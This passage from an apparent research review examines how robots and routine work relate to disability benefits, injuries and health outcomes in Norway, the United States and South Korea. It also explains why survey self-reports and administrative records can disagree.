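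Deaths are a useful check because they don't depend on anyone's decision to apply for a pension. With controls, the death rate was 6.7 percent higher for men and 5.5 percent higher for women, close to the lower Swedish estimate. Routine workers therefore probably had worse health, and their extra pensions were not just a response to losing their jobs.

The fall in employment is almost the same size as the rise in disability pensions. This suggests that most of the additional people out of work were receiving a disability pension, rather than being unemployed or living on a partner's income. The match isn't proof, because some Norwegians work while receiving a pension. The study also measured both outcomes at the end of the period, so it can't show whether people lost their jobs because they were ill or became ill after losing them.

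The link with disability was about half a percentage point stronger for each fewer year of schooling. Better-educated workers may find it easier to move into a new occupation, or their employers may give them new tasks when a machine takes over the old ones.

These findings don't show that machines caused the disabilities, since packing boxes all day can wear out a shoulder even if nobody ever automates the job. Bratsberg and colleagues repeated their analysis with the Frey-Osborne index, which estimates how likely advances in machine learning are to make an occupation automatable. The results for men were similar, but for women the link disappeared once the researchers added controls or compared sisters.

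### Whether illness comes first

Poor health might lead people into routine work rather than result from it. Hessel, Christiansen and Skirbekk (2018), in *Poor health as a potential risk factor for job loss*, combined a 2015 survey of 6,393 Norwegians with estimates of how likely each occupation was to be automated. The average probability of automation was 57 percent for men with a long-standing illness and 50 percent for other men. For women, the figures were 49 and 44 percent. After they adjusted for education and income, the link between illness and automation risk remained clear among men but not among women.

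This makes some reverse causation likely, at least among men. However, the survey recorded illness and occupation at the same time, so some of the illnesses may have begun in the job.

A rough calculation suggests that earlier illness doesn't explain the whole result for men. Suppose that a quarter of the men were already ill in 2003 and that automation scores have a standard deviation of 35 points (both numbers are invented). If ill and healthy men's scores differed by 7 points, illness would be nearly 4 percentage points more common for each standard deviation of automation risk. Suppose also that only men who were already ill ever got a disability pension. About 42 percent of them would need to have got one for the overall average to be 10.5 percent. Even under this extreme assumption, earlier illness would raise the share on a pension by only about 1.6 points per standard deviation, about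 half of the 3.3 points found without controls.

Using registers covering 900,559 employed 45-year-olds, Reme, Røgeberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The distribution of technology induced job loss* that education predicted routine work better than income, family background or visits to a doctor. Men without a university education scored 0.82 standard deviations higher for routine tasks than men with one, and the gap among women was 1.11. This larger gap probably explains why adjusting for education and family status reduced the disability estimate much more for women, from 5.3 to 2.0 points.

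### Fewer applications in American areas with more robots

Altindag and colleagues used confidential records from the Social Security Administration to count SSDI applications in 557 commuting zones. Using the European instrument, they compared changes in the yearly application rate from 2004 to 2016 between areas that gained more robots and areas that gained fewer. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents, with a 95 percent range from about 3 to 14.

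The average area gained 2.32 robots per 1,000 workers, which implies about 19 fewer applications per 100,000 residents (8.2 × 2.32). To estimate the total for the 557 areas, the researchers multiplied the 8.2 by each area's robot growth and working-age population, then added the results. With about 191 million working-age residents in these areas, this comes to roughly 35,000 fewer applications a year by 2016. This figure is not an average for every year since 2004.

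The effect is small in percentage terms. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers lowered the application rate by about three-quarters of one percent, so the average rise in robots lowered it by less than 2 percent. If people had filed these missing applications, and the agency had granted them at the same rate as the additional applications filed in the recession, about 15,000 more people would have been awarded benefits.

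Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, by 13 per 100,000 people of that age. Altindag and colleagues consider this consistent with robots taking over heavy work, since older people are more likely to have health problems that prevent them from doing such work. But the fall was 17 per 100,000 for older women and 9 for older men, and the estimate for men was uncertain. Excluding the recession years, the fall was 27 for older women and almost zero for older men. Men hold most factory jobs, so lighter factory work can't easily explain the larger fall among women.

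The 557 areas contain nearly all Americans of working age, but their recorded applications made up only 72 percent of the national total in 2004 and 62 percent in 2016. Either the local counts miss many applications or the national total includes more kinds of claim. If missing applications became more common in areas that gained robots, the estimate exaggerates the fall in applications.

### Better health or better job prospects

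Job loss usually leads to more disability claims. Altindag and colleagues cite research in which American workers displaced by Chinese imports moved onto disability benefits. Job loss could reduce applications if people were out of work long enough to lose their insurance, but then the share of people in work should have fallen in the areas that gained robots.

Between 2004 and 2016, one more robot per 1,000 workers raised the share of working-age people in work by 0.10 percentage points, a borderline result, and the share among those aged 55 to 64 by 0.28 points. This is good evidence that widespread job loss didn't cause the fall in disability benefit applications.

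The fall in applications doesn't show that anyone's health improved. Among people aged 55 to 64, a rise in employment of 0.28 percentage points means 280 more people in work per 100,000, compared with 13 fewer applications. If only one in 20 of those extra workers would otherwise have applied, better job prospects would explain the whole fall.

The timing also suggests that jobs are the explanation. Altindag and colleagues repeated the analysis for different periods and found no clear decline in applications in any period ending in 2013. Their estimates use the same areas, controls and measure of robot growth, so subtracting the estimate for a shorter period from that for a longer one gives the change in the years that only the longer period covers. For example, applications fell by 8.2 per 100,000 between 2004 and 2016 but by 15.8 between 2007 and 2016, so they must have risen by 7.6 between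 2004 and 2007.

| Period | Change in share of people in work, per robot | Change in applications per 100,000, per robot |
|---|---|---|
| 2004–2007 | −0.19 points | +7.6 (calculated) |
| 2007–2013 | +0.09 points (calculated) | −2.6 (not clear) |
| 2013–2016 | +0.20 points | −13.2 (calculated) |

Applications rose when employment was falling and fell when it was rising. If lighter work had prevented disabilities, we would expect a more gradual decline, although some health benefits could take years to appear. The table uses robot growth from 2004 to 2016 for every period, so it shows what happened in places that gained robots at some point in those years. The early rise in applications may have had nothing to do with robots.

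Some separate evidence suggests that health improved. Gunadi and Ryu found better self-rated health, less work disability and fewer people leaving jobs for health reasons among low-skilled Americans in areas with more robots. However, their estimate for self-rated health was implausibly large.

### The car industry problem

Carmakers installed 81 percent of new American industrial robots between 2004 and 2016. Altindag and colleagues calculated that car making had about 72 percent of the total weight in their estimate. Their data cover 19 industries, but the weights are so uneven that the study has only about two independent sources of variation.

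The estimate therefore mainly compares car-making areas with the rest of the country. American car sales collapsed in 2008 and 2009, General Motors and Chrysler went bankrupt, and sales then recovered strongly. A town like Carford would probably have gained jobs after 2010 even if its plant had bought no robots, and fewer of its residents would then have needed disability benefits.

Altindag and colleagues tested for this in several ways. When they controlled for the change in the car industry's share of local jobs, the estimated fall was 8.7 applications per 100,000 instead of 8.2. When they divided areas into four groups by their car employment in 1970 and allowed each group its own trend, the estimate was 8.8. Applications had also changed no differently between 1994 and 2003 in the areas that later gained robots.

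These results make it less likely that the car industry's recovery fully explains the decline, but each check has limits. The share of jobs in car making doesn't capture overtime, pay or hiring in local shops. Areas are sorted into only four groups, so Detroit is grouped with more than a hundred others, some of which may have had just a modest parts plant. The check on earlier years is imprecise. Its 95 percent range runs from a fall of about 8 to a rise of about 13 per 100,000, so it could have missed an existing decline as large as the main estimate.

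Leaving out the most exposed places is a more direct test. Lerch (2023) did this for employment between 1993 and 2014 in a doctoral thesis, *The Effects of Industrial Robots on U.S. Local Labor Markets*. One standard deviation more robot exposure lowered the share of men in work by 1.15 percentage points across all areas, by 1.29 points without the Detroit area, and by 1.56 points without the most exposed 1 percent of areas. The job losses were therefore not confined to Detroit, but leaving it out nearly doubled the margin of error, so much of the information comes from that area. Altindag and colleagues report no such estimate for disability applications.

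Dependence on one industry also makes it harder to judge how precise the estimates are. Altindag and colleagues acknowledge that these data contain less independent variation than the usual margins of error require, so the true range may be wider than 3 to 14. The same problem affects other American research in which most of the variation in robot exposure comes from car making. It is less serious for the estimate of mentally unhealthy days, which depends mainly on electronics.

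### Displaced workers who move onto benefits

Total applications can fall even if some workers displaced by robots claim benefits. Di Giacomo and Lerch (2026) estimate in *Robots and Non-Participation* that each additional robot in the United States pushed four workers out of the labour force between 1993 and 2014. In heavily automated regions, people left through early retirement or disability insurance.

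*Robots and Non-participation in the US* (Lerch, 2020), an earlier draft on white working-age men, estimated that two workers left the labour force for each robot, or about 375,000 in total. Three in ten were aged 35 to 54, and more than half of those went onto SSDI or began drawing a private pension. About half of all leavers were over 55 and retired early. Lerch also found that middle-aged people in areas with more robots reported worse physical and mental health, possibly because many Americans lose their health insurance along with their jobs. But he could not rule out that some people used SSDI as a kind of permanent unemployment benefit.

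These numbers are compatible with a fall in total applications. Three-tenths of 375,000 people is 112,500, and more than half of that is at least 56,000 over 21 years, or about 3,000 a year. That is far fewer than the 35,000 applications a year that robots may have prevented by 2016, and some of the 56,000 drew a private pension instead of SSDI. Most of the years that Lerch studied also came before applications fell.

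The number of people who leave work also depends on what benefits they can get. Abraham and Kearney (2020) argue that without disability insurance, fewer workers displaced by trade would have left the labour force. Where early retirement is easier, unwell workers may never appear in the disability figures. *Training or Retiring* describes a German study which found that robots increased early retirement among manufacturing workers, but the study did not record how many of them were ill.

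### Injury compensation in South Korea

Claims for work injury compensation are a better measure of whether robots prevent disabilities, because covered workers who get hurt receive compensation almost automatically. In *Robot Effects on Worker's Compensation Benefits*, Kim (2026) studied these claims in South Korea. According to Altindag and colleagues, robots lowered the number of claims per covered worker, and cases of permanent disability fell most.

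The available figures come from a Bank of Korea report by the same researcher, which appears to be an earlier version of the study. The Korea Times (2023) reports that between 2010 and 2019, an increase of 9.95 robots per 1,000 workers lowered injuries by 8 percent and permanent disability cases by 16.9 percent. That increase is one standard deviation of Korean robot exposure, according to Asia Business Daily's *As Industrial Robot Adoption Increases... Industrial Accidents Decrease, Health Conditions Improve*.

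The Korean results differ from American employers' injury reports, in which only milder cases clearly fell. The Korean results support the idea that robots can prevent serious injuries, but fewer injuries probably don't account for the whole fall in SSDI applications. Each additional robot per 1,000 workers was associated with about 1.7 percent fewer permanent disability cases in Korea and about 0.74 percent fewer SSDI applications in the United States. If American robots prevented disabling injuries at the Korean rate, such injuries would have to cause more than two-fifths of all SSDI applications to explain the fall. That would be a large share for a programme that also covers cancer, heart disease and mental illness.

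### Individual risk and local totals

The Norwegian and American findings can both be right. Suppose a town has 300 workers in routine jobs and 700 in other jobs. Over ten years, 14 percent of the routine workers and 9 percent of the others claim a disability benefit, or 105 people. Then the town's factory buys robots and the local economy improves. Over the next ten years, the rates fall to 12 and 8 percent, and 92 people claim. Total claims have fallen by about an eighth, but routine workers are still 50 percent more likely to claim than everyone else.

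Bratsberg and colleagues compared people in different occupations, while Altindag and colleagues measured changes in each area's total. The American researchers also repeated their analysis using each area's share of routine jobs instead of its robots. This measure is closer to the Norwegian one, but applications still fell more where routine jobs were more common, by 37 per 100,000 for each additional percentage point. The direction of the result therefore seems to depend more on whether researchers compare areas or individuals than on whether they measure robots or routine work. The estimate for routine jobs is less reliable than the one for robots because its instrument is much weaker and it omits the controls for local industry.

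The American figures include applicants whom the agency turned down, while the Norwegian figures include only people who received a pension. The share of American applicants who were awarded benefits fell from about 42 percent in 2005 to 31 percent in 2016, so trends in applications and awards can differ considerably.

The state of the job market may also matter. Norway had low unemployment throughout the study period, so even people in routine jobs had a fairly good chance of finding other work. Bratsberg and colleagues suggest that the effects could be larger in countries with more inequality and weaker social protection. In the United States, disability applications fell only once employment was recovering from a deep recession.

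The Norwegian study didn't measure robots, so it can't show whether factory workers become more or less likely to need a disability pension after robots arrive. In the German panel, greater robot exposure was associated with slightly less reported disability. Umblijs and Østbakken have linked Norwegian firms' robot imports to their workers' sick leave. Linking the same imports to disability pensions would answer the question directly.

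## Why self-reports and administrative records can disagree

Disability claims, hospital records and sick-leave records depend on more than health, and survey answers depend on how people judge and describe their health. Surveys and administrative records can therefore show opposite changes in the same workers even if neither contains a mistake.

### A threshold model

A person reports a health problem in a survey when:

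**severity of the problem + the person's tendency to report it > the survey's cut-off**

The tendency to report a health problem includes everything other than health that affects a person's answer, such as what they consider normal, what they remember and whether they feel embarrassed. How severe a problem must be before someone reports it depends on the question. Someone may count a day of worry as a mentally unhealthy day but not call it an illness.

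A record has more conditions. The problem must be serious enough, the person must seek care or a benefit, and a doctor, hospital or agency must accept the case and give it the relevant code:

**Recorded cases = people with the problem × share whose problem is serious enough × share of those who seek help × share of those whom the system accepts and codes**

Suppose distress becomes more common among 1,000 workers, but a smaller share of the distressed go into hospital.

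| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distressed workers | 100 | 120 | +20% |
| Share of them admitted to hospital | 5% | 4% | −20% |
| Admissions | 5 | 4.8 | −4% |

Suppose 5 of 100 distressed workers are admitted to hospital, and the number in distress then rises 20 percent, to 120. Admissions stay at 5 if the share admitted drops by one-sixth, to about 4.2 percent (5 ÷ 120), and fall if it drops further. In either case, hospital records would not show the rise in distress.

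Serious cases would normally increase along with mild ones. Suppose distress follows a bell curve, with 100 of every 1,000 workers above the survey's cut-off and 5 ill enough for hospital. If every worker's distress rises by a tenth of a standard deviation, those numbers rise to about 119 and 6.6. So if admissions fall while reported distress rises, either the increase was limited to mild distress or fewer seriously ill people reached a hospital.

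Sick leave figures from a survey are self-reported. Vasiakina and Dudel describe sick leave and doctor's visits as objective outcomes, in contrast to ratings of health and anxiety, but German workers reported all of them to interviewers. People draw the line between "good" and "satisfactory" health in different places, and asking about absences avoids that problem. But workers still have to remember a year's absences and be willing to mention them.

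### Survey answers checked against records and examinations

Many researchers consider questions about specific illnesses more objective than general ratings of health. Baker, Stabile and Deri (2004) tested this in *What do Self-Reported, Objective, Measures of Health Measure?* by matching Canadians' survey answers to their medical records. Errors accounted for just over 30 percent of the variation in answers about diabetes and over 80 percent for arthritis.

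The share of recorded cases that people fail to report depends on what counts as a record. *A Framework for Measurement Error in Self-Reported Health Conditions* (Li and Singleton, 2016) uses Canadian results that require at least two records of a condition within two years. Of the people with such records, 29.7 percent did not report their high blood pressure and 21.1 percent did not report their diabetes. Both figures fall below the range that *Do workers underreport morbidity?* (Datta Gupta and Jürges, 2012) quotes from the same Canadian study, from 41 percent for arthritis to 82 percent for cancer, so that range must use a different definition. Some of these patients may have been right not to report a condition, because a doctor can record a suspected cancer and later rule it out.

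*Comparing Subjective and Objective Measures of Health* (Johnston, Propper and Shields, 2007) compares the illnesses that about 18,600 English adults reported in an interview with blood pressure readings that a nurse took, usually within two weeks of the interview. Only 7.1 percent listed high blood pressure as a long-standing illness, but 34.7 percent had a high reading. Nearly 87 percent of those with a high reading had not reported the condition.

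Much of this gap comes from how the question is worded. Some people who know their blood pressure is high don't think of it as an illness. About 11 percent said their last reading had been higher than normal, and about 26 percent said a doctor or nurse had ever told them they had high blood pressure.

Between 1998 and 2003, the share of people reporting high blood pressure rose from 5.5 to 8.5 percent, while the share whose measured blood pressure was high fell from 37.1 to 31.1 percent. Johnston and colleagues conclude that people had become more aware of the condition and that treatment had improved. The survey answers alone would have suggested that the nation's health was getting worse.

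Survey respondents can't report an illness they don't know they have. High blood pressure is close to the worst case for this error because it usually has no symptoms. The error should matter much less for mentally unhealthy days, because people can hardly be unaware that they feel distressed. It matters more for diagnosed illnesses, especially among people on low incomes. Johnston and colleagues found that poorer people were more likely to have high blood pressure but no more likely to report it. Workers in routine jobs often earn less than others, so surveys that ask about diagnosed illnesses may understate how much worse their health is.

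Records and examinations also disagree. Li and Singleton combined the Canadian results with an American survey that includes a medical examination. They found that 9 percent of Americans had high blood pressure when examined but did not report a diagnosis. They estimate that nearly three-quarters of these people had a medical record of the condition, which leaves 2.4 percent of Americans undiagnosed, rather than the full 9 percent that would usually be inferred. The estimate assumes that nobody who reported no diagnosis and tested normal had a record. If 5 percent of that group did, the estimated share with a record among people with unreported high blood pressure falls from about 73 to 34 percent.

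Automation studies mostly measure changes in health, and people report new illnesses less reliably than old ones. Oksanen (2010) checked two surveys of 34,616 Finnish public employees, taken about four years apart, against national health registers. The table shows the share of registered cases that people reported.

| Condition | Existing cases reported | New cases reported |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 86% | 55% |
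| Diabetes | 96% | 62% |
| Asthma | 91% | 63% |
| Coronary heart disease | 78% | 62% |
| Rheumatoid arthritis | 83% | 63% |

Between 1 and 7 percent of people without a given disease reported having it, and such errors matter a lot when new cases are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 workers develop diabetes between two surveys. At the Finnish rate, about 12 of them report it. If 1 percent of the other 980 report it by mistake, that adds about 10 false cases, nearly as many as the 12 correctly reported.

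### Mental illness and stigma

People are less willing to report mental illness than most other conditions. Bharadwaj, Pai and Suziedelyte (2017), in *Mental Health Stigma*, compared survey answers with prescription records for about 233,000 Australians aged 45 and over. Among people who had collected medicine for depression, 36.5 percent did not report a diagnosis of depression or anxiety. For heart disease, high blood pressure, stroke and diabetes, the combined figure was 17 percent. Among people treated for both depression and diabetes, 45 percent did not report the mental illness, while 14 percent did not report the diabetes.

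Stigma may not explain the whole difference, because doctors also prescribe some antidepressants for pain. A question about whether people had recently taken particular medicines gives a fairer comparison. About 20 percent of those who had collected one of three named antidepressants did not report taking it, compared with 13 to 14 percent for other medicines. People still under-reported antidepressants, but by much less than the figures for diagnoses suggest.

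Survey answers and records may both miss the same people. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied about 1,600 people whose answers to a standard questionnaire suggested they needed mental health treatment. Those whose characteristics made them 10 percentage points more likely to hide a diagnosis were about 1.7 points less likely to get treatment in the following year, when the average treatment rate was 17.5 percent. They visited their family doctor more often, so they weren't avoiding doctors altogether.

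Men and people without a degree were among the most likely to under-report, and they are also the most likely to work near a robot. If robots harm their mental health, surveys and treatment records could both understate the harm, even when the two agree.

### Overstating and hiding illness

People without jobs may overstate an illness to explain why they aren't working or to support a benefit claim, a tendency economists call justification bias. Baker and colleagues found that for many conditions, errors in survey answers were related to whether people worked. Datta Gupta and Jürges say that in the Canadian data, people with jobs were less likely to report a condition that was missing from their medical records. This fits justification bias, although people without jobs may also have had real conditions that no doctor had recorded.

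Workers may hide an illness when they answer a survey. Datta Gupta and Jürges linked a Danish health survey from 2000 to hospital diagnoses from the previous three years. The 1,915 people in their sample had 2,401 diagnoses and did not report 48 percent of them. The unreported share was 52 percent among people who were working or unemployed and 43 percent among those outside the labour force. For back problems, the shares were 55 and 22 percent, respectively.

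Datta Gupta and Jürges suggest that workers who hide an illness from their employer may also hide it out of habit in an anonymous survey. But people with jobs may also have milder cases, which are easier to forget. People in the labour force were 7.7 percentage points more likely to leave out a condition. After adjusting for the type of illness, personal characteristics and use of health care, the gap fell to 4.7 points, with borderline statistical significance. Among workers, having a temporary contract or a short time in the job generally made no clear difference. This counts against the habit explanation, because people in insecure jobs should have the most reason to hide an illness.

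If both habits are real, automation could change survey answers without changing anyone's health. Suppose 1,000 workers have a diagnosed back problem and 450 of them report it, which is the Danish rate. If 100 of the 1,000 lose their jobs, leave the labour force and start to answer like other people outside it, the number of reports rises by 7 percent to 483, even though nobody's back has got worse. Fear of layoffs could lead the remaining 900 to report less, which would offset the increase.

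Justification bias is too small to explain the rise in mentally unhealthy days in American areas with more robots. Earlier estimates suggest that one more robot per 1,000 workers puts about four in every 1,000 adults out of work. If each of them overstated their mentally unhealthy days by 10 a month, the average for all adults would rise by 0.04 days, a tenth of the estimated effect.

Reporting habits are a bigger problem for comparisons between countries. Johnston and colleagues cite Kapteyn and colleagues (2006), who found that much of the difference in reported work disability between Americans and the Dutch came from their different thresholds for calling themselves disabled. A similar difference in thresholds could affect comparisons between American and German survey answers about robots.

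### How reporting errors affect an estimate

If errors are equally common in places with and without robots, their effect on an estimate is predictable:

**Reported share = true share × (1 − missed) + (1 − true share) × false**

A change in the true share of ill people appears in the survey multiplied by (1 − missed − false), where "missed" is the share of ill people who say they are well and "false" is the share of healthy people who say they are ill. In England, about 87 percent of people with high blood pressure did not report it and 4 percent of people without it said they had it, so the multiplier is 0.09. A true rise of 10 percentage points would appear in the survey as a rise of less than one point.

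Reporting errors that are unrelated to robots make an effect look smaller but don't reverse it unless they are extremely common. A false effect appears only if robots change how people answer. Suppose 10 percent of workers have a back problem, 30 percent of them don't report it, and 5 percent of healthy workers report one by mistake. The survey then shows a rate of 11.5 percent. If workers who dislike the new robots become more likely to call an ordinary ache a back problem, and false reports rise to 7 percent of healthy workers, the survey shows 13.3 percent even though nobody's health has changed.

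Comparing workers with themselves doesn't solve this problem, because it removes only the reporting habits that stay the same.

### Gaps and errors in records

Diagnoses in administrative records are coded into categories that can overlap. In the American hospital data, Ang and colleagues count mental illness caused by alcohol and drug dependence as mental disorders. The average hospital had about 5,900 stays a year involving mental disorders and about 1,450 involving alcohol abuse. If all the alcohol stays also counted as mental disorders, the 1.8 percent fall in alcohol stays could account for about a third of the 1.2 percent fall in mental health stays. The fall in mental health stays is therefore not separate evidence that depression or anxiety declined.

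Coding systems also change. The United States began coding death certificates with a new version of the international disease codes in 1999, in the middle of the period O'Brien and colleagues studied. A nationwide change like this has little effect on comparisons between areas, unless it altered the recorded causes of death more in some places than in others.

Employers' records can also be wrong. Gihleb and colleagues cite Arias (2014), who argues that American figures on injuries with days away from work are prone to reporting problems. This weakens the finding that robots reduced only milder injuries, because the data on more serious injuries may be too unreliable to show a decline.

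Sick-leave records leave out short absences. The minimum length recorded ranges from a few days in Norway to two weeks in Sweden and 60 days in the French study. If 100 workers each take two extra two-day absences, they miss 400 days of work that appear in none of these records. The different minimums could help explain why sick leave rose after Norwegian factories bought robots but not among Swedes in declining occupations. They could be the main reason only if most of the extra Norwegian leave consisted of absences of two weeks or less, and the two studies also measured very different changes at work.

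Access to care matters most in the United States, where people who lose their health insurance along with their jobs may go to hospital less even as their health gets worse.

However, job loss alone can't explain the fall in mental health stays that Ang and colleagues found. Stays fell by 1.2 percent for an increase of about 0.15 robots per 1,000 workers. By Acemoglu and Restrepo's estimate, that increase puts only about 0.06 percent of adults out of work. Even if none of them had a mental health stay after losing their jobs, they could account for the whole fall only if they had previously been about 20 times as likely as other adults to have one. Relatives who lose cover at the same time would add far too few people to make up the difference.

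Benefit records depend on rules and on what applicants expect. If an agency starts refusing more claims, some people may decide not to apply, so applications fall along with awards. Deshpande and colleagues (2026), cited by Altindag and colleagues, attribute the national decline in disability insurance after 2010 mainly to fewer applications, and to a lesser extent to lower award rates, among lower-skilled men whose employment had risen. Changes in eligibility were not the main cause, which suggests that the job market affected the number of claims more than the formal rules did.

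### Comparing the American robot studies

The table shows what happened to five health measures in American areas with greater robot exposure.

| Measure | Type | Population and years | Direction | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentally unhealthy days | Self-reported | All adults, 2005–2011 | More | Gihleb and colleagues |
| Self-rated health | Self-reported | Low-skilled people in cities | Better | Gunadi and Ryu |
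| Mental health admissions | Hospital records | Patients aged 18–65, 1996–2010 | Fewer (borderline) | Ang and colleagues |
| Overdose deaths | Death certificates | Working-age adults, 1993–2007 | More | O'Brien and colleagues |
| SSDI applications | Benefit records | Working-age residents, 2004–2016 | Fewer | Altindag and colleagues |

The results are mixed within both the surveys and the records. One survey shows worse health and the other better health. In the records, deaths rose while hospital admissions and benefit applications fell.

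Measurement could most easily explain the conflict between mentally unhealthy days and mental health admissions. Robot exposure rose by an average of 0.37 robots per 1,000 workers between 2005 and 2011, which implies roughly 2 to 4 percent more mentally unhealthy days and, by Ang and colleagues' estimate, about 3 percent fewer admissions. If the number of distressed people rose in proportion to those days, both results could be right as long as the share of distressed people admitted to hospital fell by 5 to 7 percent. The calculation is rough, partly because the two studies measure exposure differently, but a fall of that size is plausible.

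The share of distressed people admitted to hospital would have to fall specifically in the places that gained robots, since a national trend towards fewer admissions would not affect the comparison. That could happen if the extra distress was mostly mild, or if people worried about their jobs put off treatment, but neither study can test this.

The results may also conflict because the data cover different people, places and years, rather than because they measure health differently. Admissions fell mainly among people under 35, while the survey average includes pensioners. The hospital data leave out several car-making states and start nine years before the survey analysis. Researchers could test this explanation by using survey answers from the same states, years and age groups as the hospital data. If young people's bad days also fell in that sample, the two measures would agree.

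Mental health admissions fell while overdose deaths rose, but these trends conflict less when we compare similar age groups and conditions. O'Brien and colleagues found that deaths rose among the middle-aged, and hospital stays for opioid abuse also rose among people aged 45 to 54. Total mental health admissions, which fell, also include younger patients and many conditions other than addiction. Deaths can also rise without any increase in admissions because some people who overdose die before they reach a hospital bed.

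Mentally unhealthy days and self-rated health are both self-reported, so the difference between surveys and records can't explain why those two results conflict. The questions and populations differ, and the way people judge their health may also matter. A worker with a bad back may rate his health as poor while he has to lift car parts and as fair once a robot lifts them, even if his back is the same. His answer would then describe how well his health suits his job. He benefits from no longer lifting the parts, but a doctor who examined him would find no improvement.

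The results for SSDI applications and self-reported mentally unhealthy days differ more because the studies cover different years than because they use different measures. The clear fall in applications came after 2013, while the analysis of mentally unhealthy days ended in 2011. In the years that both studies cover, their results conflict little.

The two estimates also depend on different industries, mainly electronics for mentally unhealthy days and car making for SSDI applications. Distress could have risen in electronics towns during the recession while car towns recovered after it, and each estimate would then be correct for the towns it mainly reflects.
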